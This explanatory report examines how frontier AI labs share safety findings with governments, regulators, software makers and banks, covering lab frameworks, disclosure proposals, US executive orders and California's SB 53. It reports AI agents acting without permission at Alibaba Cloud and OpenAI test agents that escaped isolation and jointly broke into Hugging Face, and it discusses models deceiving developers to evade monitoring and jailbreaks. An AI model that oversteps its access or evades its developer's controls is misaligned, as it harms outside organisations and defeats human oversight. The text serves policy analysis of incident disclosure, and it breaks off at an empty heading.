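# Sharing frontier AI safety findings with governments, regulators, banks and critical firms

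## What labs' risk assessments contain and who sees them

AI labs are the companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They test each model for dangerous abilities, monitor how customers use it and track incidents. An incident is an event in which a model, its safeguards or its security failed and harm occurred or could have occurred. A lab's risk assessment records how dangerous a model could be, how the lab tested it and which protections are in place. A finding is a single result from the assessment, monitoring or an incident that someone outside the lab might act on.

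Labs may learn of a danger before the institutions it threatens, and those institutions often have powers that labs lack. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published test results for Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of labs by a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, reports that Mythos found thousands of flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser, with the cheapest runs costing under $50. Anthropic could limit who used Mythos, but it could not repair another company's browser or order a bank to install the repair. The browser's maker can repair it, and a bank supervisor (a public authority that oversees individual financial firms and can require them to fix weaknesses) can order the bank to install the repair,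 provided that somebody tells them in time and in enough detail. But a description that lets a software maker fix a flaw also helps an attacker exploit it, and labs have trade secrets to protect.

### How a lab assesses a model

Five of the nine companies in the Index have published a framework for assessing catastrophic risks; Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have not. The Index's reviewers judged Anthropic's the most detailed. Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July, is therefore a good guide to the steps, though other labs may do less.

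A risk assessment starts with a threat model, which specifies who might use the AI model to cause harm, with what resources, and to do what. In one of Anthropic's threat models, an AI model helps people with an undergraduate science degree or similar background make and use a chemical or biological weapon. In another, an AI model gives a well-funded team help for which the team would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists.

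Next, staff test the model's capabilities by setting it tasks drawn from the threat model. They try to find the most it can do, which may be well beyond what an ordinary user sees. The released version would refuse many of these tasks, so the leading labs test a "helpful-only" variant without the usual refusals and connect it to software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. A more direct method is the human uplift trial, a controlled experiment that measures how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm. The Index's reviewers found that no company had run one on the flagship models they graded.

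Staff then test the safeguards. These include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), access controls for trusted users, and protection of the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy. Red teams attack the system to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Some labs also pay outsiders who find jailbreaks.

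The lab uses both sets of results to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold that calls for stronger protection. Anthropic's policy has four such thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and one covers the automation of research. The research threshold is the closest to a numerical one. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold still takes a good deal of judgement. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but conceded that ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

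None of the four thresholds concerns cyberattacks. Anthropic's reports may cover more than these four, but the Mythos figures in the Index come from a separate research post. A bank that read only the formal risk reports might miss the kind of result that matters most to it.

Finally, the lab decides whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for release. They then inform the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Both must approve the report if the case for going ahead rests largely on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other developers' models already pose. According to the Index, OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory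 Group.

### What labs publish and what they hold back

A system card is a technical document that a lab publishes with a new model, describing the model's capabilities, limitations and safety test results. Anthropic added a second format, the risk report, in February 2026. A risk report covers all of the company's publicly released models together, plus any internally used model that poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models. It describes the threat models, test results and protections, estimates the remaining risk, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk.

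Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each covers the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If staff establish a danger just after that date, it might not appear in a report for half a year or more. Anthropic's policy requires a separate published analysis sooner in two cases: when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. Even 30 days may be too long for a software maker with an unpatched product.

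The public gets an edited version. Anthropic may remove material to comply with the law or contracts, protect intellectual property or personal privacy, or keep dangerous details from people who would exploit them. It commits to marking every cut and aims to give a short reason for each. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which predates this format, already promised key evaluation materials "with sensitive information removed".

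At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the unredacted report, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal cuts. Anthropic must send a near-complete copy to an independent reviewer only if the public version omits information important to judging the risk and the report covers a model past the research threshold, which *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes as a very high bar. The Trust can also request a review. The reviewer comments publicly on the report's reasoning and on whether the cuts were reasonable.

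These arrangements barely involve governments, though Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to novel chemical and biological weapons and share them with policymakers, along with recommendations for early detection. Otherwise, officials, regulators and bank security chiefs see only the public version unless a law, a contract or a voluntary briefing gives them more.

### Five kinds of finding

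What an outsider can do with a finding depends on its kind.

A capability finding is evidence that a model can do something dangerous, whether or not anyone has used it that way. Suppose testers show that a model can break into a company's network unaided. The finding is useful mostly because it gives people time to prepare, since there is no victim to warn and no single product to fix. A bank supervisor could ask banks how quickly they install patches, and a government laboratory could repeat the test before ministers rely on the result.

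A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could exploit. If a lab's model finds one in a widely used browser, the browser's maker can write a patch and every firm that runs the browser can install it. It is usually obvious whom to tell about a vulnerability, which is not true of a finding about a model's capabilities.

A misuse finding is evidence that someone has used or tried to use a model to cause harm. In November 2025 Anthropic published an account of what it called the first reported cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. A lab that discovers such a campaign can close the accounts involved. The targets can search their own systems for traces, and the police can try to identify those responsible. Other labs can check whether the same group has used their models. OpenAI's regular misuse reports make this check easier by naming groups, such as Storm-2035.

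A model can cause an incident without an ill-intentioned user. For example, an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, might change files without authorisation during a test. The Index's reviewers noted a roughly similar incident at Alibaba Cloud, which they described as "agentic behaviors without permission", and thought the company had handled it properly. An organisation whose systems the agent reached can contain the damage. A regulator can demand an explanation and compare it with reports from other labs. Engineers at those labs may want to check their own agents for the same behaviour.

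The fifth kind is a weakness in the lab's safeguards, such as a jailbreak that gets a model to give instructions it should refuse. Other labs can try the same jailbreak on their own models. A company that has built a product on the affected model can add a filter or switch off a feature, and a government tester can check whether the lab's fix works. Publishing a jailbreak before the lab fixes it mostly helps people who want to use it.

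One attack can produce several findings. If criminals jailbreak a model and use it to enter a hospital's network through an unknown software flaw, the hospital needs the traces of the intrusion, the software maker needs details of the flaw, and other labs need details of the jailbreak. The government may care mostly that the model was able to break in.

### Sharing, reporting and response

Labs disclose information about AI risks under different arrangements, and people often use the names for them interchangeably. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry association, distinguishes three of them.

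| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a defined period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Between many parties | One way, typically from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Giving authorities an overview of safety and security | Containing the incident and repairing the damage |
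| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The lab's own teams and the affected parties |

Sharing is usually voluntary. For example, a lab might brief an agency on early test results because both find it useful. Reporting is generally required by a law, an order or an agreement once an event meets a set definition. Response is the work of stopping an incident, and the lab's own technical, legal and security teams mostly lead it.

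The Forum argues against merging confidential exchange with mandatory reporting, first because it would weaken trust. If describing a near miss in a confidential exchange triggers a legal duty to report, a lab's lawyers will tell its engineers to share less next time. Broad definitions of what must be reported may also cause an authority to overlook a serious report among the false alarms, while vague definitions lead companies to interpret the duty differently, so their reports can't be compared. The Forum also objects to deadlines that assume a company already knows the root cause, because they produce early and unreliable reports. An authority with the power to receive reports may also lack the staff to act on them.

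Much of this is plausible, particularly the last point. The association's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which would have to file the reports, so one would also expect it to take this position. The brief cites lessons from aviation and nuclear energy but gives no case in which a broad reporting duty reduced voluntary sharing.

Reporting starts with an event, and a dangerous ability that nobody has used is not ordinarily an event. Under the Forum's division, a government would therefore normally learn of such an ability only if the lab chose to share the finding. As of May 2026, the Forum's members had an agreement to share certain information with one another, but the Forum was only beginning to explore something similar with governments. The agreement covers weaknesses in AI models, threats to AI models and capabilities of concern. A flaw that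 a model discovers in somebody else's browser does not clearly fit any of these categories.

### What labs promise and how others have scored them

In late 2025, a Future of Life Institute grading sheet quoted an unusually firm voluntary promise from Anthropic: "We will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed protections above the second level of the company's safety scale. That sentence is missing from the institute's Summer 2026 sheet and from the governance section of version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy. The institute instead lists a compliance framework under which Anthropic classifies incidents and reports them to authorities by the legal deadlines. This suggests that notification now depends on an incident having occurred rather than on a model's capabilities, which would give authorities less early warning.

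Google DeepMind's wording is softer. If the company concludes that a model has reached a critical capability level that poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, it will "aim to share" relevant information with appropriate authorities where this helps the safety of frontier AI. The word "unmitigated" arguably narrows this commitment more than "aim" does, because a lab that trusts its own safeguards has nothing to send, even if a rival with weaker safeguards is months away from the same capability. Meta commits to giving authorities a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, "as appropriate". OpenAI said in its response to the Institute's survey that it has no written requirement to notify any external body. The Institute found no commitment from xAI or Mistral. For the three Chinese companies, it cited national rules on reporting unlawful content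 and user misuse, which do not deal directly with catastrophic risks.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, most of them adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and a company that adopted every best practice already present among its peers would have scored 54%. Most of the frameworks hedged significant steps, including a pause in development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which makes it hard for an outsider to tell afterwards whether the company kept its word. The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do.

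Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to assess companies' conduct more directly in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* In 2023 the White House secured eight commitments from fifteen companies, and Apple joined in 2024. One commitment was to share information with governments and other companies about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had itself published by 31 December 2024. Two of them independently scored each company on every indicator, agreed in about 76% of cases and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

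The average company scored 53% overall. Only two of the sixteen companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, earned the point for sharing information with government. Nine earned the point for sharing it with other companies. All sixteen earned the point for belonging to a forum because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, then the federal body for testing AI models. The standard for government sharing was stricter than for forum membership. The information had to be non-public, so testimony to Congress did not count.

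A zero in this study means that the search did not find sufficient public evidence. Wang and colleagues point out that the companies had mostly not promised to publish proof, and that some may have lacked the authority to disclose what they had told a government. The 12.5% could therefore understate how much the companies shared. It could also overstate sharing by the two companies that passed, since they earned the point for agreements that gave the Institute access to their models. Such agreements do not show that a particular warning reached an official. The evidence is also nearly two years old.

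The Summer 2026 Index is more recent but harder to interpret. It gave Anthropic a B+ in its information-sharing domain, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+, and the other five companies a D or D-. Reviewers from a panel of seven outside experts read evidence that the Institute had collected from public documents and a company survey. Each reviewer gave each company one letter grade for the whole domain, weighting its ten indicators as they saw fit. The Institute averaged these grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

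Only one of those ten indicators concerns incident reporting and notifying governments. Others cover whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, how it lobbies on AI laws, whether it answered the Institute's survey and whether it endorsed an Institute-backed statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. OpenAI can therefore hold a B- with no written requirement to notify anyone. The domain grade roughly measures openness towards the public. A government that wants to know whether a lab would notify it can learn more from the sheet for the incident-reporting indicator. Even for that indicator, the Institute has to take company statements as true, and its evidence stops on 3 June 2026.

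## Deciding which institutions should receive a finding

Labs rarely specify who will receive the findings they promise to share. Google DeepMind, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, mentions only "appropriate government authorities" and "other external organisations". A lab that discovers its model can break into company networks therefore has to draw up its own list of recipients. It could tell a government testing institute, a cyber agency, the finance ministry, the makers of the software that the model broke into, the largest banks and its own competitors. Any of them might prevent some of the harm but might also leak the finding.

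### Five questions about each recipient

The lab should first write down what harm it expects and which institutions could reduce it. It can then ask five questions about each one.

1. Can it act on the finding? The lab should be able to name the action, such as writing a patch, ordering banks to install one or repeating a test. Being interested is not enough.
2. Can it act in time? A supervisor that needs a year to change its rules cannot help with a flaw that attackers will find next month.
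3. Can it protect the information? This depends on its computer security, on how many of its staff would read the report and on whether a court or a freedom-of-information law could force it to publish.
4. Does it have a conflicting interest? A competitor might use the finding in its marketing, and a software maker might prefer that nobody ever hears of the flaw.
5. Would a less detailed version serve? If a bank would do exactly the same thing after reading one paragraph as after reading forty pages, it should get the paragraph.

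Three of these questions overlap with criteria in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which argues that a government body needs information security, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. The paper says governments still have to build up this combination. Its list leaves out speed, which matters a great deal when a flaw must be patched before an attacker exploits it.

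An institution that cannot act on a finding should normally get nothing until the finding is safe to publish. A slow institution has no use for the details of a flaw that the software's maker will patch within weeks, but it may need to hear first about a danger that will grow over several years. An institution with poor security should usually get less detail. A conflict of interest matters less when the institution is the only one that can fix the problem, as with the maker of a faulty browser. The lab should then also tell somebody else, so that the institution can't quietly ignore the report.

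A lab can share a finding at roughly four levels of detail. The first is a warning that a danger exists, with advice on what to do about it. The second is a summary, which adds what the model did, how sure the lab is and which kinds of system are at risk. The third is a technical report with enough detail for a specialist to judge or repeat the work. Google DeepMind's framework describes something close to this, covering the model's relevant characteristics, the design and results of the tests, and the planned safeguards. The fourth is access to the model itself.

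Researchers disagree about whether governments should also learn how the lab built the model. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an American early-warning system, would keep the model's architecture, training data and training techniques out of reports, because thieves could use them to develop a competing system. ("Dual-use" capabilities could do serious harm but may also help defenders.) Kolt and colleagues would send this information only to governments, because officials who don't understand the technology will struggle to regulate it. That is a fair argument for informing the people who draft AI laws, but a cyber agency that has to warn hospitals next week doesn't need to know how the lab trained the model. A report of a single finding should therefore normally leave that information out.

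### What each recipient can do

Government testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, are the natural recipients of capability findings. They need access to the model as well as the report to repeat a lab's test. They cannot patch a browser or give orders to a bank. Their main conflict of interest is that they often depend on labs' goodwill for access, which may make them reluctant to criticise those labs.

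Cyber agencies can warn thousands of organisations at once. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) already runs systems for sharing threat information with other agencies and private firms. Deciding whether to report a flaw to an intelligence agency with a cyber role is harder. The National Security Agency (NSA), for example, protects American government networks but also breaks into foreign ones, so it may benefit if a flaw stays unfixed. A lab that reports a flaw to such an agency should report it to the software maker at the same time.

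Finance ministries can coordinate a national response, and supervisors can make banks act. To decide whether banks need to install patches faster, a supervisor has to know what the model can do, how soon attackers might have something similar and which kinds of system are exposed. A summary is usually enough for this, and the supervisor does not need the instructions for an attack.

The software maker, at the other extreme, needs every detail of the flaw in its own product and nothing about anyone else's. It may also be embarrassed and want to delay. To deal with this, the usual practice in cybersecurity is coordinated disclosure, in which whoever found the flaw tells the maker privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed period.

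Banks, power utilities, cloud providers and other critical firms (companies whose failure would disrupt essential services) mostly respond to a finding by installing the patch. Until a patch exists, they can watch for attacks or disconnect the affected system, and a warning gives them enough information to do either. But a firm that attackers have already broken into needs a full technical account of the intrusion.

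Sharing findings with other labs is awkward because they are competitors, but only they can fix the same weakness in their own models. Kolt and colleagues propose giving them information about risks and safeguards while withholding all information about development. An incident report would describe the hazardous use but omit the model's architecture, training methods, data and computing power. They would also remove the reporting lab's name where the report could damage its reputation, though they acknowledge that readers can sometimes guess the name from the tests.

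Kolt and colleagues would send independent specialists much the same safety information as they would send to other labs. They would choose specialists who have expertise the government lacks and are good at spotting how someone could exploit a system. These specialists would also advise officials on what labs should report. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* acknowledges that each additional researcher with access may discover a problem but may also publish it too early.

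The public can install updates, stop using a product and put pressure on politicians. Those are good reasons to publish a finding eventually, but rarely to publish it before there is a fix.

The table applies the five questions to cyber findings. Each entry is the most detail that the recipient ordinarily needs.

| Recipient | Capability | Software flaw | Misuse | Incident | Weak safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
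| AI testing institute | Technical report and access | Summary, as evidence of capability | Summary | Technical report | Technical report and access |
| Cyber agency | Technical report | Technical report if many organisations are at risk | Technical report | Technical report if the model reached outside systems | Summary |
| Finance ministry or bank supervisor | Summary | Warning | Summary if financial firms are targets | Summary if financial firms are affected | Warning if banks rely on the model |
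| Software maker | Warning | Technical report on its own product | Technical report if attackers used its product | Technical report if its product played a part | Nothing, unless it uses the model |
| Bank or other critical firm | Warning | Warning, then the patch | Technical report if it is a target, otherwise a warning | Technical report if the model reached its systems | Warning if it uses the model |
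| Other labs | Summary | Nothing, unless they use the software | Summary of the group and its methods | Summary | Technical report |
| Independent researchers | Summary, with access for a few testers | Technical report after the patch | Summary | Summary | Technical report for those testing the fix |
| Public | Summary at release | Warning when the patch is ready | Summary after the investigation | Summary after containment | Summary after the fix |

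A lab can depart from the table when the answers to the first two questions justify it. For example, a large bank that writes its own software may be able to use the model to search its code for flaws. In that case it resembles a software maker and might need access.

### Sending findings through a coordinator

Even a careful lab may not know which official to call, and an independent researcher with an alarming result probably won't. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, which draws on interviews with 66 experts, proposes three roles to address this. Finders are the labs, contractors, government testers and outside researchers who discover a dual-use capability. They report it to a coordinator, preferably a government office, which sorts the reports and passes the important ones to defenders. Defenders are the organisations that can reduce the harm, including agencies, labs,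 cloud providers and specialised firms.

The proposal would assign each type of risk to a working group led by one agency. CISA would lead on cyberattacks and the health department on biological weapons. The coordinator would manage risks that fit no existing agency, such as models that act on their own against their operators' wishes. It would need technical expertise, good relations with labs and agencies, impartiality and very strong security. The estimated cost is about $8 million a year, for 15 staff who would handle between 100 and 1,000 reports.

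Staff would also need a shared scale of urgency. The proposal borrows this idea from a system that sorts software flaws into categories such as "Track", "Attend" and "Act". Agreeing on what the categories mean could be difficult. One official might take "high" danger to mean ten expected deaths, and another might take it to mean a thousand or more.

Kolt and colleagues are less keen on a single entry point and suggest that cyber and biosecurity agencies might receive reports in their own fields directly. This is probably faster for the largest labs, which already know these agencies. The coordinator is more useful to everyone else and for findings that don't clearly belong to one agency. The two routes can coexist, since *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* treats the coordinator as a minimum and would still let labs contact agencies directly.

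Kolt and colleagues also propose reciprocity among labs, under which only those that contribute information receive any. This gives labs a reason to join and stops others from benefiting without contributing. However, a jailbreak could then work on a non-member's model without the people able to fix it knowing. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement has the same limitation, and five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index are not members of the Forum. A lab could reasonably keep its full reports for contributors and still warn any company whose users are in danger.

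*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 specialists on whether 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The measure with the strongest agreement overall was safety incident reports and security information sharing, which between 70% and 91% of the specialists, depending on the risk, agreed would be effective.

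That is encouraging but doesn't show which institutions to tell. Uuk and colleagues defined the measure as disclosure to "appropriate stakeholders such as select governments", so respondents never compared a cyber agency with a bank. The definition covers actual harms, near misses and security threats, but does not mention a dangerous ability that nobody has used. Respondents also had to assume that the law required the measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it, which removes most of the practical difficulty. Only a quarter of the 303 people invited completed the survey, and 7.9% of those worked in industry. One respondent warned that recipients could be overwhelmed by reports.

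Parts of these proposals now exist in the United States, at least on paper. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required labs to report some test results to the Commerce Department. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* questioned whether the underlying defence-production law could support a permanent duty, and recommended that Congress write a firmer one. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which told the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA by 2 July. A summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes the clearinghouse as a voluntary body that works with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find and confirm software flaws, decide which to fix first and coordinate patch distribution.

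The clearinghouse resembles the coordinator from the 2024 proposal, but it handles only software flaws rather than every kind of dangerous capability. The order deals with capabilities separately, through a classified test of models' cyber abilities, so neither scheme covers biological findings. A model that passes the test's threshold counts as a "covered frontier model", and labs may choose to give the government early access to it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's note *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* adds that officials can share their assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate.

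The order also puts the Treasury in charge, whereas the 2024 proposal gave it a supporting role in cyber matters under CISA. This could help banks, since it knows the financial sector well. Funding may be a problem, however, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse for the 2027 financial year. The $8 million estimate was for at most 1,000 reports a year, but Anthropic's Mythos alone found thousands of flaws.

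*AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 research agenda, ranks information and incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. It describes the lessons of AI failures and attacks as "learned in isolation and shared inconsistently, if at all", which suggests that the new arrangements still need much improvement.

### Telling a few institutions or many

The argument for sharing a finding with only a few institutions is that it could leak to attackers. According to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, defenders can prepare in time only if hostile groups don't yet know about a capability or can't get hold of a model that has it. A leak removes the first protection. It may help attackers even without technical detail, because once they know an attack is possible, they know what to try.

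People who favour wide circulation can reply that neither protection lasts. Other developers will train models with the same capability at falling cost, and institutions that were not told will have lost time to prepare. The proposal's cyber scenario ends well because defenders get a year to patch critical systems before a hostile state builds a similar model. If they had only three months, withholding the finding from most critical firms might do more harm than a leak.

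Their second argument is that sharing findings with only a few institutions protects those that are already well defended. Large banks have security teams and contacts at the labs. Attackers who can no longer get into large banks may turn to small ones. Executive Order 14409 names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as intended beneficiaries of the clearinghouse, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, so the White House was evidently aware that smaller institutions are less protected.

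A community bank with two IT staff could probably do little with a technical report, and it buys most of its software from outside suppliers. When a flaw is in a widely used product, a lab can usually do more by telling the supplier, because that protects all of the supplier's customers at once. This works less well for old systems that no supplier maintains, and for findings about AI capabilities, where each bank has to look at its own defences.

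The third argument is that a lab deciding privately which firms to warn can favour its customers and investors, and the firms it leaves out won't know they have anything to complain about. Under Executive Order 14409, the government can help labs choose which firms get early access to a covered frontier model, as the think tank IAPS explains. But the government may also choose unfairly. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says in The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* that this gives the executive "a great deal of discretion", which it could use against companies.

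As long as the information is dangerous, somebody has to choose which institutions receive it. A lab or agency can make that choice easier to check without revealing the finding by publishing its criteria in advance, stating afterwards how many institutions it told and setting a date for telling the rest. Written confidentiality rules would also let it include some firms it would otherwise leave out.

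A lab can resolve much of the dispute over who should receive a finding by separating the warning from the technical report, because many people can use the warning but few need the report. The decision is harder when even a warning would reveal too much, for example because it has to name the one product that contains the flaw.

### How quickly the risk of a leak grows

If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a technical report before the danger has passed, the chance that none of n recipients leaks it is 0.99^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^n. The 1% figure is illustrative.

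| Recipients | Chance of at least one leak | Increase from one more recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.90 percentage points |
| 40 | 33% | 0.67 percentage points |
| 150 | 78% | 0.22 percentage points |

Leaks at different institutions are probably not independent. If forty banks download the report from the same portal, one intruder can take it from all of them. Recipients may also get careless when they think everyone in the industry already knows. Even if each recipient's chance of leaking is known to be 1%, the chance of at least one leak among 40 recipients could be anywhere from 1%, if leaks always happened together, to 40%, if they never overlapped. Recipients also differ in their security, and some hold far more than one report. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers, and a single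 break-in there might expose findings from several labs.

The lab then has to compare the risk of sharing the report with the damage the recipient could prevent. If a leak would cause $1 billion of damage, the eleventh recipient adds about $9 million of expected damage on the assumptions above. The lab should include that recipient only if it would use the report to prevent more damage than that, as a large payment processor might well do. Going from 40 recipients to 150 adds about $450 million of expected damage, or roughly $4 million for each added recipient. A small bank that can only wait for the patch would not prevent that much damage by reading the report.

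If the 110 newcomers instead get a warning, and a leak of that warning would cause $10 million of damage, the whole group adds less than $7 million in expected damage, or about $60,000 each. A small bank could easily prevent that much damage by disconnecting one vulnerable system. Real damage figures would be guesses, but the comparison shows why cutting the detail often matters more than cutting the list of recipients.

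The table's last column can be misleading. Once 150 institutions have the report, one more recipient adds little to the risk of a leak, but only because the report has probably leaked already. A lab should therefore weigh a large expansion as a whole rather than one recipient at a time.

### When the finding is biological

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* also works through a hypothetical biological case. Academic researchers testing an AI tool for biological design before its release get it to produce plausible designs for dangerous viruses. Some designs work like known pathogens but have quite different genetic sequences. Companies that make DNA to order generally screen orders against lists of known dangerous sequences, so they might unknowingly sell the DNA for these designs. Forecasts suggest that many other groups could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months.

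Few institutions can act on a finding that an AI tool can produce dangerous biological designs that get past DNA companies' screening. The tool's developer can restrict it to people with a known employer and a legitimate purpose. The health department can lead the response, and a defence laboratory can confirm that the designs are viable. The need for testing is another reason to keep the list of recipients short, because making what the designs describe may be dangerous and, for most people, a crime. The DNA companies need to know what kind of design their screening misses to develop a better method. Vaccine developers may be able to use the tool themselves.

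Other labs with similar tools should test them for the same ability. Kolt and colleagues would share the results of biological tests with governments, all participating labs and independent specialists. This seems reasonable for a summary of the results, but the designs themselves should go only to the laboratory that has to check them and perhaps to the people rebuilding the screening. The proposal's provisional working group has eleven bodies besides the health department, and most of them could work from a summary.

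A leaked virus design would also stay dangerous for longer than a leaked software flaw. A software maker can end most of the danger by distributing a patch, but screening, vaccines or treatments may take years to catch up with a virus design. Each recipient therefore has to keep the secret for much longer.

Banks have nothing to patch, screen or test in response to a biological finding. The proposal's biological working group does not include the Treasury, although the Treasury's cybersecurity office is in the groups for cyberattacks and for models that act on their own. If the danger of a pandemic rises, a supervisor may want banks to check their plans for staff absences, and it can ask for this without mentioning the model.

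## Reports that laws require labs to send to governments

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union each require labs to report certain incidents to a named office, and each also collects some information about risks before anything goes wrong. None of their laws requires anyone to pass a finding to a bank supervisor, a bank or any other critical firm. The three American laws define a reportable incident so narrowly that labs would not have to report most of the findings described so far.

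### California

The earliest of the state laws is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning developers that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

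It is hard to tell which labs must send these reports, because labs rarely publish how much computing power they used. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) found that in late January 2026 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to be frontier developers, and only OpenAI was publicly known to be a large frontier developer. That list is probably out of date.

Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event count:

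1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The lab loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

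A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model also gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder.

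These definitions leave large gaps. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the lab would probably not have to report the theft. It might not have to report a gang that used a model to rob a hundred banks either, because the gang was supervising the model. SB 53's protections for employees who raise concerns do cover property damage from stolen weights, so the omission from the reporting duty may be a drafting mistake.

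The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows how much the wording of these laws matters. Narayan (2026) recounts in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased internal model, with the usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face together.

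The attack is not known to have injured anyone. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts, says that no incident disclosed by the leading labs had caused more than $1 billion of damage. That leaves only the fourth category. The exception for tests would probably not apply, because OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking rather than deception. But OpenAI could argue that the agents got around its controls without deceiving anyone.

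Even when an incident qualifies, the report can be very short. The lab must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It does not have to name the victim, describe the method of attack or identify the safeguard that failed. It may file an amended report later. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the lab must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

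Large developers have a second duty, which may prove more useful. They must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and tell the Office about. This is the only part of SB 53 that routinely gives the state unpublished information about a danger before anyone is harmed. For models they release, large developers must instead publish a summary of their risk assessments.

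California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but SB 53 does not let it order a lab to change or withdraw a model. If a large developer fails to report an incident, the state's Attorney General can sue it for up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, though SB 53 sets no fine for them.

### New York and Illinois

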